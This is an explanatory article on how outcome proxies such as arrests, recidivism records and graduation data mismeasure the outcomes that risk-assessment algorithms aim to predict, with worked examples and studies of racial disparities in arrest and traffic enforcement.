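# Measurement bias in outcome proxies such as graduation time and recidivism records, and its effect on algorithmic decisions

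## What is measurement bias in an outcome proxy?

Measurement bias in an outcome proxy is a systematic gap between the outcome an institution records and the one it wants to know about. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but its databases record arrests. A university wants to know whether an applicant will do well as a student, but it has only grades and graduation dates. Criminologists have written about the gap between crime and arrest since at least the 1960s. Such gaps have drawn new attention because institutions now predict outcomes with algorithms trained on these records. If the records are less accurate for one group than for another, the predictions can differ between the groups even when both behave alike.

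Over 60% of the US population lives in places that use risk assessment instruments, according to a 2019 count by the Pretrial Justice Institute cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). These scoring tools estimate the chance of a future event, such as rearrest or failure to appear in court, and judges consult them when deciding whom to release before trial. Schools and colleges use similar tools to identify students who may fail or drop out.

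### How a model learns from labels

A predictive model is a formula that uses known facts about a person to estimate something unknown. To build one, developers gather past cases and record each case's features, such as age or number of earlier arrests, and its outcome, which they call the label. A training procedure then adjusts the formula until its estimates are as close as possible to the labels. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) give an example with 1,000 cases, in which developers use 600 to fit the model, 100 to choose between versions of it and 300 to test the chosen version.

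All 1,000 labels come from the same source. If arrest stands in for crime in the training cases, it also does so in the test cases, so the test cannot show how far arrest differs from crime. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that a model may look accurate about rearrest but be quite inaccurate about actual crime.

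The intended outcome is what the decision-maker wants to predict, and the proxy outcome is the recorded variable used in its place. Label bias is a systematic gap between the two. Developers use proxies for different reasons. Nobody can observe all criminal behaviour, whereas a hospital could assess its patients' health needs in detail but usually has not done so. Liu and colleagues stress this distinction because it affects the remedy. A hospital can get better labels by putting more money and effort into collecting them, but no amount of spending will produce a complete list of crimes.

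For a yes-or-no outcome such as reoffending, the recording rate is the share of actual cases that appear in the record. If police arrest 60 of every 100 people who reoffend, the recording rate for reoffending in arrest records is 60%.

### Constructs and validity

Social scientists studied this problem long before computer scientists did, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their vocabulary to algorithms. A construct is an abstraction that no one can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness or a defendant's risk of recidivism (a return to offending). To measure a construct, a researcher must choose something observable and assume how the two are related. The crudest assumption is that they are identical, as when a study treats income as socioeconomic status.

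COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment instrument that US courts have used, uses arrests as a proxy for reoffending. Its documentation defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years." Jacobs and Wallach point out that this definition leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and counts arrests of people who did nothing wrong.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. Reliability is the degree to which it gives the same result when repeated. Some proxies are unreliable. A model of teacher effectiveness gave a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. An arrest database is reliable in the sense that two clerks who look up the same person will find the same entry, but their agreement doesn't show whether the entry reflects offending.

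A common way to check validity is to see whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach caution that this check can mislead, because COMPAS scores would probably agree with the scores of any other tool that also treats arrest as crime. Coston and colleagues suggest that before building anything, developers write down what they would ask an oracle who could answer any question about the future. Developers can then compare that question with the outcomes in their data and consider for which people the two are likely to differ.

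### Three kinds of error

How much harm label errors do depends on their pattern. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, begin with the classical model, in which an observed value equals the true value plus an error. In their example, a person who watches three hours of television a day answers two hours on one occasion and four on another. This kind of random error has no consistent direction, so it averages out over many answers. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, an earlier version of their paper, note that with enough data, a model trained on labels with purely random noise converges on what it would have learned from correct values.

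That reassurance fits quantities such as hours better than it fits yes-or-no labels, where a person who reoffended can only err towards "no" and everyone else only towards "yes". A short formula shows what happens. Let *p* be the true share of a group with the intended outcome, *r* the recording rate, and *f* the share of people without the outcome who get a record anyway. Then:

recorded rate = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

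Suppose clerical errors flip one label in ten at random, so that *r* is 90% and *f* is 10%. A group with a true rate of 40% then has a recorded rate of 42%, and a group with a true rate of 20% has a recorded rate of 26%. The difference between the groups shrinks from 20 to 16 percentage points, but the first group still has the higher rate.

Systematic error that is equal for all groups makes the measured rates wrong but largely preserves comparisons between groups. If 60% of outcomes are recorded in every group and nobody gets a false record, a true rate of 40% appears as 24% and a true rate of 20% appears as 12%. Both measured rates are too low, but the first is still twice the second. Anyone who knew the recording rate could divide by it to recover the true rates.

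Differential measurement error is error whose size or direction differs between groups, so it distorts comparisons between them. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more. Anyone who took the profiles at face value would overestimate the height difference between the sexes. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) describe how some lenders' records count only loans that people repaid through formal banks. Immigrant communities have historically borrowed more through informal channels, so the records can understate how reliably their members repay.

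### A worked example

Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 people, 400 of whom reoffend. Police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in A and 30% of those in B, and they arrest nobody wrongly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 400 (40%) | 400 (40%) |
| Recording rate | 60% | 30% |
| Reoffenders with a record | 240 | 120 |
| Reoffenders without a record | 160 | 280 |
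| Recorded rate of reoffending | 24% | 12% |

A model trained on these labels will estimate that people in A carry twice the risk of people in B, provided its features include group membership or something correlated with it, such as a postcode. The true risk is the same in both groups, so the difference in the estimates reflects policing rather than conduct.

The developers could not detect this bias from the arrest data. The earlier example had the same recorded rates, 24% and 12%, but recording was equal and the true rates were 40% and 20%, so the twofold difference was real. An analyst needs information from outside the record to tell the two situations apart.

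### How the gap arises

Suresh and Guttag describe three ways a proxy can go wrong. The worked example shows one of them, in which the measurement process differs between groups. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with a company that counts workers' mistakes at several factories. If the company watches one factory more closely, it will find more mistakes there, and it may then watch that factory even more closely. They see the same pattern in criminal justice. Because police patrol minority communities more heavily, the relationship between crime and arrest is different for the people who live there.

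The law paper *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a hypothetical tool that uses a person's neighbourhood to predict arrest. The tool correctly predicts that someone from a heavily policed area is more likely to be rearrested, but its score wrongly suggests that the same person is more likely to commit a crime. The paper attributes this error to the human decision to treat rearrest as a proxy for reoffending.

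Measurement bias can also arise when the accuracy of the data differs between groups, even if everyone goes through the same process. Medical datasets often use a diagnosis as a proxy for having a condition. Doctors misdiagnose or overlook some painful conditions more often in women, so the diagnosis is a less accurate label for women than for men.

The remaining route is oversimplification. Student success has many sides, but a developer who needs a single number may settle on grade point average (GPA), the mean of a student's course grades. Suresh and Guttag object that GPA ignores other signs of success, which may appear in different parts of the student population. Even if the registrar enters every grade correctly, GPA captures only part of what the college hoped for. The error is differential if the forms of success that GPA leaves out are more common in one group than another. This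 case also has no obvious recording rate, because there is no agreed list of successful students to compare with the record.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove measurement bias. Suresh and Guttag contrast two imaginary colleagues. One trains a model to detect heart attacks, finds that it misses too many in women, and improves it by adding more records of women who had heart attacks. The other trains a model to judge job applicants, using people's ratings of earlier candidates, and finds that it underrates women. Adding more women does not change his model, because the new ratings are prejudiced in the same way as the old ones. Similarly, the recorded rates in the worked example would still be 24% and 12% with a million people in each group.

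### Neighbouring problems

Several other data problems look like label bias but need different remedies. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, separate them with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. They write Y* for the intended outcome, Y for the proxy outcome, X for the features available to the model, Z for what only the human decision-maker knows (such as what a social worker hears on the telephone) and D for the decision. X and Z influence the decision, and in most real settings the decision then influences both Y* and Y. Label bias, which they call outcome measurement error, arises when Y mismeasures Y*. It can occur even if the decision has no effect on the outcome, whereas the other four problems in their framework occur only when the decision does affect it.

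Selective labels are the best known of the four. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date and has little chance to commit a new crime, so the data contain no useful outcome for people whom judges detained. Similarly, a university never learns what grades its rejected applicants would have earned. The labels that do exist may be accurate. In the worked example, by contrast, all 2,000 people have a label, but 440 of the labels are wrong.

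Selection bias and confounding also make missing outcomes harder to handle. Selection bias arises because judges and admissions officers do not choose at random, so some kinds of people are scarce among the cases with known outcomes. Confounding arises when these officials relied on information that is related to the outcome but missing from the dataset. Statistical adjustment then cannot fully correct for the missing outcomes.

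Decisions can also change the outcome, which Guerdan and colleagues call an intervention effect. Suppose a college tutors students who are likely to fail, and many of them pass. Their "passed" labels are accurate, but they don't show who would have failed without tutoring, which is what the college wanted to know. A model trained on those labels may rate similar students as unlikely to fail and lead the college to tutor them less.

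The framework divides the developer's work into two steps. A measurement model connects the proxy outcome, Y, to the intended outcome, Y*, and a prediction model then estimates the result from the features. Developers can test the prediction model on held-out cases, but the measurement model has to rest on assumptions because Y* is missing from the data. Developers who train directly on the proxy also make an assumption, which is that Y* equals Y. This assumption is common. Guerdan and colleagues found it in 66 of the 72 experiments they reviewed on people who make decisions with the help of a model.

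They also recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment they credit to Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what would still be worrying about it. In the worked example, a perfect predictor of arrest would flag 240 people in A and 120 in B. It would miss the other 440 people who reoffend, 280 of them in B.

Bias in a predictor, an input to the model, is different from bias in the outcome label. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of "days worked in the past three years" as a measure of job stability, which understates the stability of women who took maternity leave. Arrest data can introduce both kinds of bias, since many tools use earlier arrests as a predictor and rearrest as the label. Developers can correct for a biased predictor if the labels are accurate. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of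 Fairness* (2018), they can fit a separate model for each group when the predictor relates to the outcome differently across groups. If the labels are biased, separate models would not remove the bias, and in the worked example they would predict 24% for one group and 12% for the other.

A difference between groups may be real and still result from injustice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even if someone could measure crime perfectly, leaving no statistical bias in the data, crime rates would still reflect how society treats people and which acts it defines as crimes. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias. In the formula, label bias concerns *r* and *f*, while past injustice can alter *p*. Better records would remove the false difference between A and B but not a true one, and the decision-maker would have to settle on other grounds whether to act on the true difference. Arrest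 data can contain both kinds of difference, because the neighbourhoods that police patrol most heavily may also be ones where poverty has led to more crime.

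## What does a recidivism record count, and what does it miss?

A recidivism record lists actions taken by officials, such as arrests, convictions and prison admissions. Governments relied on such records long before developers used them as labels. *The Limits of Recidivism* (National Academies, 2022) reports that recidivism had become a common measure of prison systems' performance by the late 1960s. It concludes that recidivism rates are an imprecise and incomplete proxy for a return to crime. The records miss many offences and include some events that are not offences.

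### From offence to record

An offence can go unrecorded at several stages. First, the police have to learn of it, either from someone who noticed it or by discovering it themselves. The National Academies cite a national survey of US residents about crimes against them, which found that victims or others reported only 40% of violent victimizations and 33% of property victimizations to the police in 2020. Offences without a direct victim, such as drug possession, are seldom reported, so their discovery depends largely on where the police look.

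The police must then record the report as a crime, identify a suspect and make an arrest. An unsolved burglary appears in crime statistics but does not appear in anyone's criminal history. After an arrest, prosecutors decide whether to bring a charge, a court convicts or acquits, and a judge chooses the sentence. A person who is fined for shoplifting has a new arrest and a new conviction, but is not counted among people who went back to prison.

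The share of offences that reach the record is the product of the shares that pass each stage. If the police learn of 40% of offences and make an arrest for a quarter of those, arrest data contain 10% of offences. The share of offenders with a record can be much higher, because many people offend more than once. If each offence carries an independent 10% chance of arrest, a person who commits ten offences has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of a record. Arrest data therefore identify frequent offenders more reliably than people who offended once. Recording also depends on seriousness, and the National Academies think that official records capture the most serious crimes reasonably well.

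Researchers can also ask people what offences they have committed. Self-reports include offences the authorities never learned about, but people may be unable or unwilling to answer accurately, depending on where they are in the justice system and who is asking, the John Jay College Research and Evaluation Center warns in *Recidivism* (2026). Policy therefore still depends mostly on official records.

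### Records without an offence

A recidivism record can include people who did not commit a new crime. Police sometimes arrest innocent people, and courts sometimes convict them, but a more common reason is a technical violation, which is a breach of the conditions of parole (supervision after prison) or probation (supervision in the community). For example, missing an appointment with a parole officer can send a person back to prison, even though it is not a crime. *Going Back to Jail*, from the Institute for Justice Research and Development, describes 35 technical violations among participants in a study of people leaving incarceration, all of which involved a rearrest but no crime.

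Technical violations of parole, such as missed appointments, are hard to separate from crimes in the data. When a person on parole is arrested for burglary, some police agencies record the arrest as a parole violation, some as a burglary and some as both, according to *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 30 States in 2005*, a US Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) study by Durose, Cooper and Snyder. Excluding every parole violation will therefore remove some real offences from the data, but including them all will count some technical violations as crimes.

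A technical violation can also hide later offending. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *It's COMPASlicated* that a person who returns to jail for a violation is no longer free to be rearrested. If the label is a new arrest for a crime, that person may be counted as a success.

Most definitions of recidivism probably understate the true rate, but not always. The National Institute of Corrections, a US federal agency, advises that any definition will understate it, because official records show only crimes that led to an arrest or conviction. In the notation introduced earlier, however, the recorded rate is too high whenever (1 − *p*) × *f* exceeds *p* × (1 − *r*), that is, when people with a false record outnumber reoffenders without one. If 60% of a group reoffend and the recording rate is 80%, the record misses 12% of the group. False records would have to cover 30% of the people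 who did not reoffend to cancel that out. Wrongful arrests alone are unlikely to reach that level, but a measure that counts every return to prison might do so in a place that sends many people back for technical violations.

### How the rate changes with the definition

Durose and colleagues followed a sample representing 404,638 people released from state prisons in 2005. They used criminal history records from all 50 states and measured recidivism in six ways.

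| Event counted as recidivism | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 67.8% | 76.6% |
| Arrest that led to a court adjudication | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Arrest that led to a conviction | 45.2% | 55.4% |
| Arrest that led to a jail or prison sentence | 36.2% | 44.9% |
| Arrest that led to a prison sentence | 22.0% | 28.2% |
| Return to prison for a new sentence or a technical violation | 49.7% | 55.1% |

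The arrest figures cover 30 states, the next four rows cover 29 and the last row covers 23, so small differences between rows may reflect the mix of states. The large differences come from how recidivism is defined. The five-year rate was 77% by one definition and 28% by another. The last two rows differ by 27 percentage points, which suggests that about half of the people who returned to prison had no new prison sentence.

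Records show fewer convictions than arrests for several reasons. Some people who were arrested were innocent, and others were guilty but had their cases dropped. In other cases, the record of the outcome may be missing. Durose and colleagues found that the share of arrests with a recorded court outcome varied between states, but they could not tell whether the courts worked differently or had failed to report outcomes.

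A stricter definition lowers *f*, the rate of false records, because a court has examined the evidence. It also lowers *r*, since many real offences never lead to a conviction, and fewer still lead to prison. Each further stage also depends on another official's discretion. If two people commit the same offence, a judge may send only one of them to prison, and prison data will then count only that person as a recidivist.

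The definition of recidivism can change which of two groups has the higher rate. About 71% of people who had been in prison for a violent offence were arrested again within five years, compared with more than 80% of those who had been in prison for a property offence. But 33.1% of the violent group were arrested for a new violent offence in that time, compared with 28.5% of the property group and 28.6% of the whole cohort. A model would therefore tend to rate property offenders as the greater risk if it was trained on any arrest, and as the smaller risk if it was trained on violent arrests.

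The recidivism rate also depends on the follow-up window, the period in which a new event counts. In the 2005 cohort, 43.4% had a new arrest within one year, 59.5% within two, and 83% within nine, after the Bureau of Justice Statistics extended the study. A longer window captures more offending, but the data take longer to collect. Developers who want five-year outcomes must train models on data about people who left prison at least five years ago, under the policing and parole rules of that time.

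US states have no common standard for counting recidivism. Thirty-six count any return to state prison within three years, according to the CSG Justice Center's *50 States, 1 Goal* (2026). Utah counts only returns for a new crime and reports a rate of 18%. Pennsylvania counts new arrests as well as returns to prison and reports 47%. Kentucky follows people for two years, and Vermont excludes returns of 90 days or less. The Center therefore tracks trends within each state and does not rank the states.

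A recidivism trend can mislead even when the definition stays constant. The share of people who returned to prison within three years fell from about 50% for the 2005 cohort to 39% for the 2012 cohort, according to the Council on Criminal Justice, a US research organisation. The Council suggests that much of the fall may have come from states' limits on imprisonment for technical violations. The Bureau of Justice Statistics reported in *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021) that the three-year arrest rate fell by less, from 68% to 62%. The smaller fall in arrests fits the Council's explanation, but the cohorts differed in their states, ages and criminal histories, and the Bureau advises against comparing them directly.

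### The National Academies' critique

The National Academies committee objects to the gaps in the data and also argues that a yes-or-no label misrepresents how people stop offending. Research on desistance, the process of giving up crime, finds that it is usually gradual and includes setbacks. In the committee's example, a person who once committed armed robbery is later arrested for shoplifting. A recidivism measure counts this as a failure, although the shift to a less serious crime may be a sign of progress. The committee wants researchers to supplement yes-or-no measures with the frequency and seriousness of offences and the time between them.

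Those additions would give a fuller picture, but they would not remove label bias if researchers still counted offences by counting arrests.

The committee also warns that a recidivism rate depends on whom it covers. Most people who have been to prison never return, but about half of those released at any given time do. Both can be true because people with many prison terms appear in many release cohorts. Suppose six people serve one term each and four people serve four. Six of the ten people never return, but 12 of the 22 releases, or 55%, lead to another term. A person leaving prison for the first time is much less likely to return than the rate for a release cohort implies.

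Avoiding prison is also a narrow definition of success. The committee recommends measuring health, housing, work, family ties and personal well-being, partly through surveys. It also asks researchers who report recidivism to state exactly which official action they counted, so that readers don't mistake a rate of return to prison for a rate of crime.

### Which outcomes do the tools predict?

Risk assessment instruments predict different events. The Public Safety Assessment, which many US courts use before trial, gives separate scores for failure to appear in court, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. COMPAS treats a new arrest within two years as recidivism. In England and Wales, probation staff use the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS), which estimates the chance of a proven reoffence, meaning one that ends in a conviction or a formal caution.

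RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, has a stricter label. It predicts "penal recidivism" within five years of release, which requires a court to impose a prison sentence and the person to enter prison to serve it (Singh and Castillo, 2026, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*). A return to prison alone isn't enough. Spanish cases can take years, so some people finish one sentence and then go back to prison for a crime they committed before it began. Counting every return would label them as recidivists even if they had committed no crime since their release.

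The stricter label takes more work because staff must apply a complex set of legal rules to each case, and they do so too rarely to keep RisCanvi's training data current. Singh and Castillo turned the rules into a program, had specialists in sentence enforcement correct its labels on random samples, and revised it until its labels matched theirs. The program then labelled 17,542 releases, about 17 times as many cases as RisCanvi now learns from, and classed 39% as recidivist. Automated labelling removes a practical reason for using rearrest instead, but the stricter label still omits offences that did not lead to prison.

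These differences make scores hard to compare. Bao and colleagues cite a validation study of the Public Safety Assessment in Kentucky in which only 26% of people with the highest scores had a new arrest. Across instruments, the predicted chance of rearrest for people in the "high-risk" category ranges from 10% to 42%. A judge who reads "high risk" needs to know which event the score predicts and how likely it is.

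In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) argue that failure to appear and later offending are comparatively clear benchmarks for testing predictions. They are clearer than the correctness of a legal opinion, for example. However, the clear benchmark for later offending is arrest rather than the crime itself.

### Why failure to appear is not flight

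US courts accept few reasons for holding a defendant before trial, two of which are preventing flight and preventing violent crime. Developers often describe a model that predicts failure to appear as a model of "flight risk", but Bao and colleagues object that failure to appear usually means missing a hearing for any reason, while flight means running away from the legal system.

In surveys, people say they missed hearings because of work conflicts, scheduling problems and lack of transport. These problems are more common among poorer defendants, so the error is likely to vary with income. A yes-or-no label also omits the hearings a person attended, so someone who came to nine hearings and missed the tenth gets the same label as someone who left the country.

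The choice of label also affects what a court does with the prediction. A defendant who is likely to flee may need close supervision or detention, while one who is likely to miss court because of a problem such as a missed bus may need a text message reminder, help with transport or childcare at the courthouse. A model trained on failure to appear combines both risks in one score, so the judge can't tell from the score which response would work.

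### Errors from data processing

Researchers who turn official files into a dataset can introduce errors of their own. Durose and colleagues had to remove entries in which a state had recorded an issued warrant as an arrest. They also had to identify people who had died, who would otherwise count as successes because they could not be rearrested. Of the 70,878 people in the original sample, 1,595 had died, and the criminal history system recorded fewer than a tenth of those deaths. The researchers found most of the others in a Social Security file.

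Better record-keeping can raise the recorded rate of reoffending even when behaviour hasn't changed. In 12 states included in both the 2005 study and an earlier one of prisoners released in 1994, the three-year arrest rate rose from 66.9% to 71.6% after adjusting for differences between the cohorts. The arrest rate for violent crime barely changed, from 21.3% to 21.8%. Over those years, police agencies began sending more minor arrests to the central files. Durose and colleagues could not determine how much of the rise this explained, and they advise against comparing the two studies' published rates.

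The best-known example of a processing error concerns COMPAS. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, a US news organisation, obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, then searched public records for later arrests. The resulting dataset became a standard test case for research on algorithmic fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes how the journalists linked scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. This method can miss a person whose name a clerk misspelled, or merge two people who share a name and date of birth. Durose and colleagues avoided most such mistakes by using identification numbers based on fingerprints.

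Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica applied a cutoff date inconsistently in the file it built to study recidivism within two years. The arrest data ended around 1 April 2016, so only people assessed by 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica removed people assessed after that date if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they did. For example, a person assessed in October 2014 stayed in the file only if police arrested them again. As a result, everyone in the file who was assessed after 1 April 2014 was a recidivist.

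The error added 998 people to the file, which raised the share with a new arrest within two years from 36.2% of 6,216 people to 45.1% of 7,214. Using the higher figure as the county's recidivism rate would overstate that rate by about a quarter, even if recidivism is defined as a new arrest.

Barenstein's correction hardly changed the false positive rate, because that rate depends only on people without a new arrest, and the error had not affected them. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had not flagged, also stayed almost the same. The correction therefore does little to settle the dispute over COMPAS's fairness, which centers on false positive rates. It matters more for the share of flagged people who later had a new arrest, which the uncorrected file overstates.

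Bao and colleagues add that the two-year window was a poor fit for a pretrial score, which concerns the period before a case closes. ProPublica also counted arrests after that point, when a new arrest would call for a new assessment. Bao and colleagues found it hard to tell how the dataset treated people who had spent part of the two years in jail. If those people tended to have high scores, leaving them out would narrow the range of scores and distort estimates of the tool's accuracy.

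Researchers sometimes use an uneven cutoff on purpose. Singh and Castillo trained their models on all releases from 2010 to 2014, plus the recidivists released from 2015 to 2018. They left out the non-recidivists from those later years because their five-year windows had not closed before 2019. The test set included everyone released in 2019, and the training method gave equal weight to errors on recidivists and non-recidivists, which limits the effect of the extra recidivists. But because every training case from the later years is a recidivist, if prison staff changed how they recorded some feature after 2014, the model could wrongly treat the new practice as a sign of reoffending.

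## Do arrest records misstate differences in offending between groups?

As the worked example showed, arrest data alone cannot answer this question, so researchers compare arrests with other evidence of who committed crimes. Most of this research compares Black and White people in the United States. It suggests that police often enforce drug and traffic laws more heavily against Black people than their share of offending would predict. The evidence on violent crime is mixed, and in some places arrests may understate offending by Black people relative to White people.

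### Three ways to check arrests

Victim surveys collect people's accounts of crimes against them, including crimes they never reported. The main US survey, the National Crime Victimization Survey, covers more than 70,000 households and interviews everyone aged 12 or older twice a year. Victims who saw the offender can describe the offender's race, and researchers compare these descriptions with the race of the people police arrested. *Racial Disproportionality in U.S. State Prisons* (Beck and Blumstein, 2017) explains that this comparison works only for crimes in which the victim and the offender meet, such as robbery, rape and assault. It leaves out murder, because the victim cannot be interviewed, and drug dealing, which has no direct victim. The survey's sample is also too small to describe most individual cities.

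Self-reports can fill some of these gaps, including drug dealing, if people answer accurately. However, many self-report studies follow a narrow group. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, give the example of a study of adolescents in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. That study's findings may not apply to older people or other places.

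Police incident reports describe each crime known to police, whether or not an arrest followed. They cover millions of incidents and let researchers calculate how often police made an arrest. They omit crimes the police never heard about, and they contain little information about an offender nobody saw.

Surveys usually give a group's share of offenders rather than its recording rate, but the shares are enough for a comparison. Let *s* be the group's share of offenders and *a* its share of arrestees. Then:

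group's recording rate ÷ everyone else's recording rate = [*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)] ÷ [*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)]

If a group accounts for 30% of offenders but 50% of arrestees, police arrest its offenders at 2.3 times the rate of other offenders. If the two shares are equal, the arrest rates are equal too. But these rates are averages, so they can hide errors that run in opposite directions in different places.

### Drug offences in Seattle

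Arrests for drug dealing depend largely on where officers look and which drugs they look for. *Race, Drugs, and Policing* (Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst, 2006) compared the people arrested for delivering drugs in Seattle with estimates of who delivered them. The estimates drew on sources that included a 2002 survey of people at the city's needle exchange and three months of observation at two open-air drug markets. The arrest data came from police reports on every drug delivery arrest between January 1999 and April 2001. Black people made up 64% of those arrested, but an estimated majority of the people delivering drugs were White.

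If most sellers were White, fewer than half were Black. Even if half were Black, the formula would give Black sellers a recording rate 1.8 times that of other sellers, so the real ratio was probably higher.

Much of the gap came from a police focus on crack cocaine. *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle* (Beckett, 2004), an earlier report on the same data, estimated that crack accounted for about a third of outdoor drug deals but more than 74% of delivery arrests. Black people were 79% of those arrested for delivering crack and 64% of all delivery arrestees, which implies that they were about 22% of those arrested for delivering other drugs. If crack had made up a third of delivery arrests, and the racial make-up for each drug had stayed the same, Black people would have been about 41% of arrestees instead of 64%.

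The choice of drug was only one cause. Black people also made up a larger share of heroin arrestees than of heroin sellers, and police largely ignored outdoor markets where most of the heroin sellers were White. Beckett considered several neutral explanations, including crime rates, residents' complaints, and the violence and health problems linked to crack, but none accounted for the pattern.

The estimates of who sold drugs are less certain than the arrest figures because nobody can observe a representative sample of drug deals. A needle exchange is a poor place to find people who smoke crack, and Beckett acknowledges that most crack users may not have been White. A legal defence organisation commissioned the 2004 report for a criminal case, though its conclusions draw on several independent sources. Beckett's follow-up report with the same title found that the disparity persisted, with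 Black people making up 8% of Seattle's population but 67% of delivery arrestees in 2005 and 2006.

### Speeding and traffic stops

Speeding is one of the few offences that researchers can measure directly. In *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) used phone location data from 270,000 drivers, who made about 25 million trips in ten US cities. For each police beat, or patrol area, they calculated the share of driving time spent at least 15 km/h (about 9 mph) over the limit. They then compared these shares with records of nearly 800,000 police stops for speeding.

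The amount of speeding in an area had almost no relationship to its racial make-up (a correlation of 0.04). But after adjusting for driving time and speeding, Cai and colleagues estimated that a beat where 75% of residents were not White had about 20% more speeding stops than a beat where 75% were White.

That average conceals large differences between cities. The model's estimates put stops in the first kind of beat at nearly three times the number in the second in Mesa, Arizona, but about 45% lower in Houston. The Houston result is fragile, since a different statistical model put the difference close to zero. Cities vary partly because police concentrate on small areas. In each of the ten cities, neighbourhoods with 10% of the residents had 56% to 76% of the speeding stops. Choosing to patrol one area instead of another can therefore change which racial group receives the most police attention,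 even if nobody intended this.

The phone data came from drivers who may be more careful than average. The researchers adjusted for where drivers lived and repeated the analysis with another company's data, which showed similar variation between cities and a larger average gap. The comparison also assumes that speeding patterns did not change much over time, because the stops and the driving came from different years. In Mesa, for example, the stops took place between 2014 and 2016 and the driving in 2019 and early 2020.

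This study measured enforcement by area, so it could not show whether police treated drivers on the same road differently. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) tests this with data on 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33% more likely than White drivers to receive a speeding citation. The University of Michigan's Ford School notes that the analysis includes only about 1,400 citations, partly because Lyft drivers have good reason to obey the speed limit.

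Speed cameras offer another comparison, because they record passing cars without an officer choosing whom to stop. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (2024) compares the racial make-up of drivers ticketed by cameras and drivers stopped by police in Chicago with that of all road users. On roads with cameras, the ticketed drivers were closer in racial make-up to road users than the stopped drivers were.

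A stop for speeding can lead to an arrest as well as a ticket. Cai and colleagues point out that officers may discover drugs, an expired licence or a missed court date during the stop. If two people carry the same drugs but police stop one of them more often, that person is more likely to end up with an arrest record.

### The case for trusting violent arrests

Police usually learn of violent crimes from a victim or witness and have less freedom to ignore them. Many researchers therefore regard arrests for violence as a better measure of offending than arrests in general. Beck and Blumstein tested this by comparing victims' descriptions of offenders in 2010 with the adults police arrested that year. The last column of the table applies the formula above to their figures.

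| Offence | Black share of adult arrestees | Black share of offenders, according to victims | Recording rate for Black offenders relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rape and sexual assault | 30.7% | 33.8% | 0.87 |
| Robbery | 51.5% | 53.8% | 0.91 |
| Aggravated assault | 32.4% | 32.5% | 1.00 |
| Simple assault | 30.2% | 27.5% | 1.14 |
| All four | 31.9% | 33.0% | 0.95 |

The shares are close for every offence. For the four offences together, police arrested Black offenders at a slightly lower rate than others, whereas heavier policing would produce a higher rate. Beck and Blumstein conclude that arrest is a good indicator of involvement in non-fatal violent crime, but they do not extend this to drug, weapons or public-order offences, where patrol patterns and street searches affect who gets arrested.

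Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, studied a risk assessment instrument that federal probation officers use. Among 34,794 people, a given score corresponded to about the same chance of a new arrest for Black and White people. If arrests measure offending less well for one group than the other, this result doesn't show that the tool predicts offending equally well for both. Fogliato and colleagues quote Skeem and Lowenkamp as calling arrests for violent crime "the most unbiased criterion" available. Skeem and Lowenkamp also acknowledge that racial differences in criminal history reflect both people's behaviour and officials' decisions, in proportions that vary by type of crime.

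Two further arguments support the use of violent arrests. Several earlier studies of police incident reports found that White suspects were at least as likely as Black suspects to be arrested, and police have limited discretion over whether to make an arrest for a serious violent crime. But the national figures could match even if arrest rates varied widely from city to city. A risk assessment instrument that covers several cities would then underestimate risk in some and overestimate it in others.

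### Violent arrests in 16 states

Fogliato and colleagues looked for this kind of variation in the National Incident-Based Reporting System, which collects police incident reports for the FBI. They used data from 2007 to 2016 from the 16 states that reported all their crimes through the system. To keep the comparison simple, they included only incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White, and excluded cases that police closed for a reason other than an arrest, such as the offender's death. This left about 3.5 million incidents, more than three quarters of them simple assaults.

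| Offence | Incidents with a White offender that led to arrest | Incidents with a Black offender that led to arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

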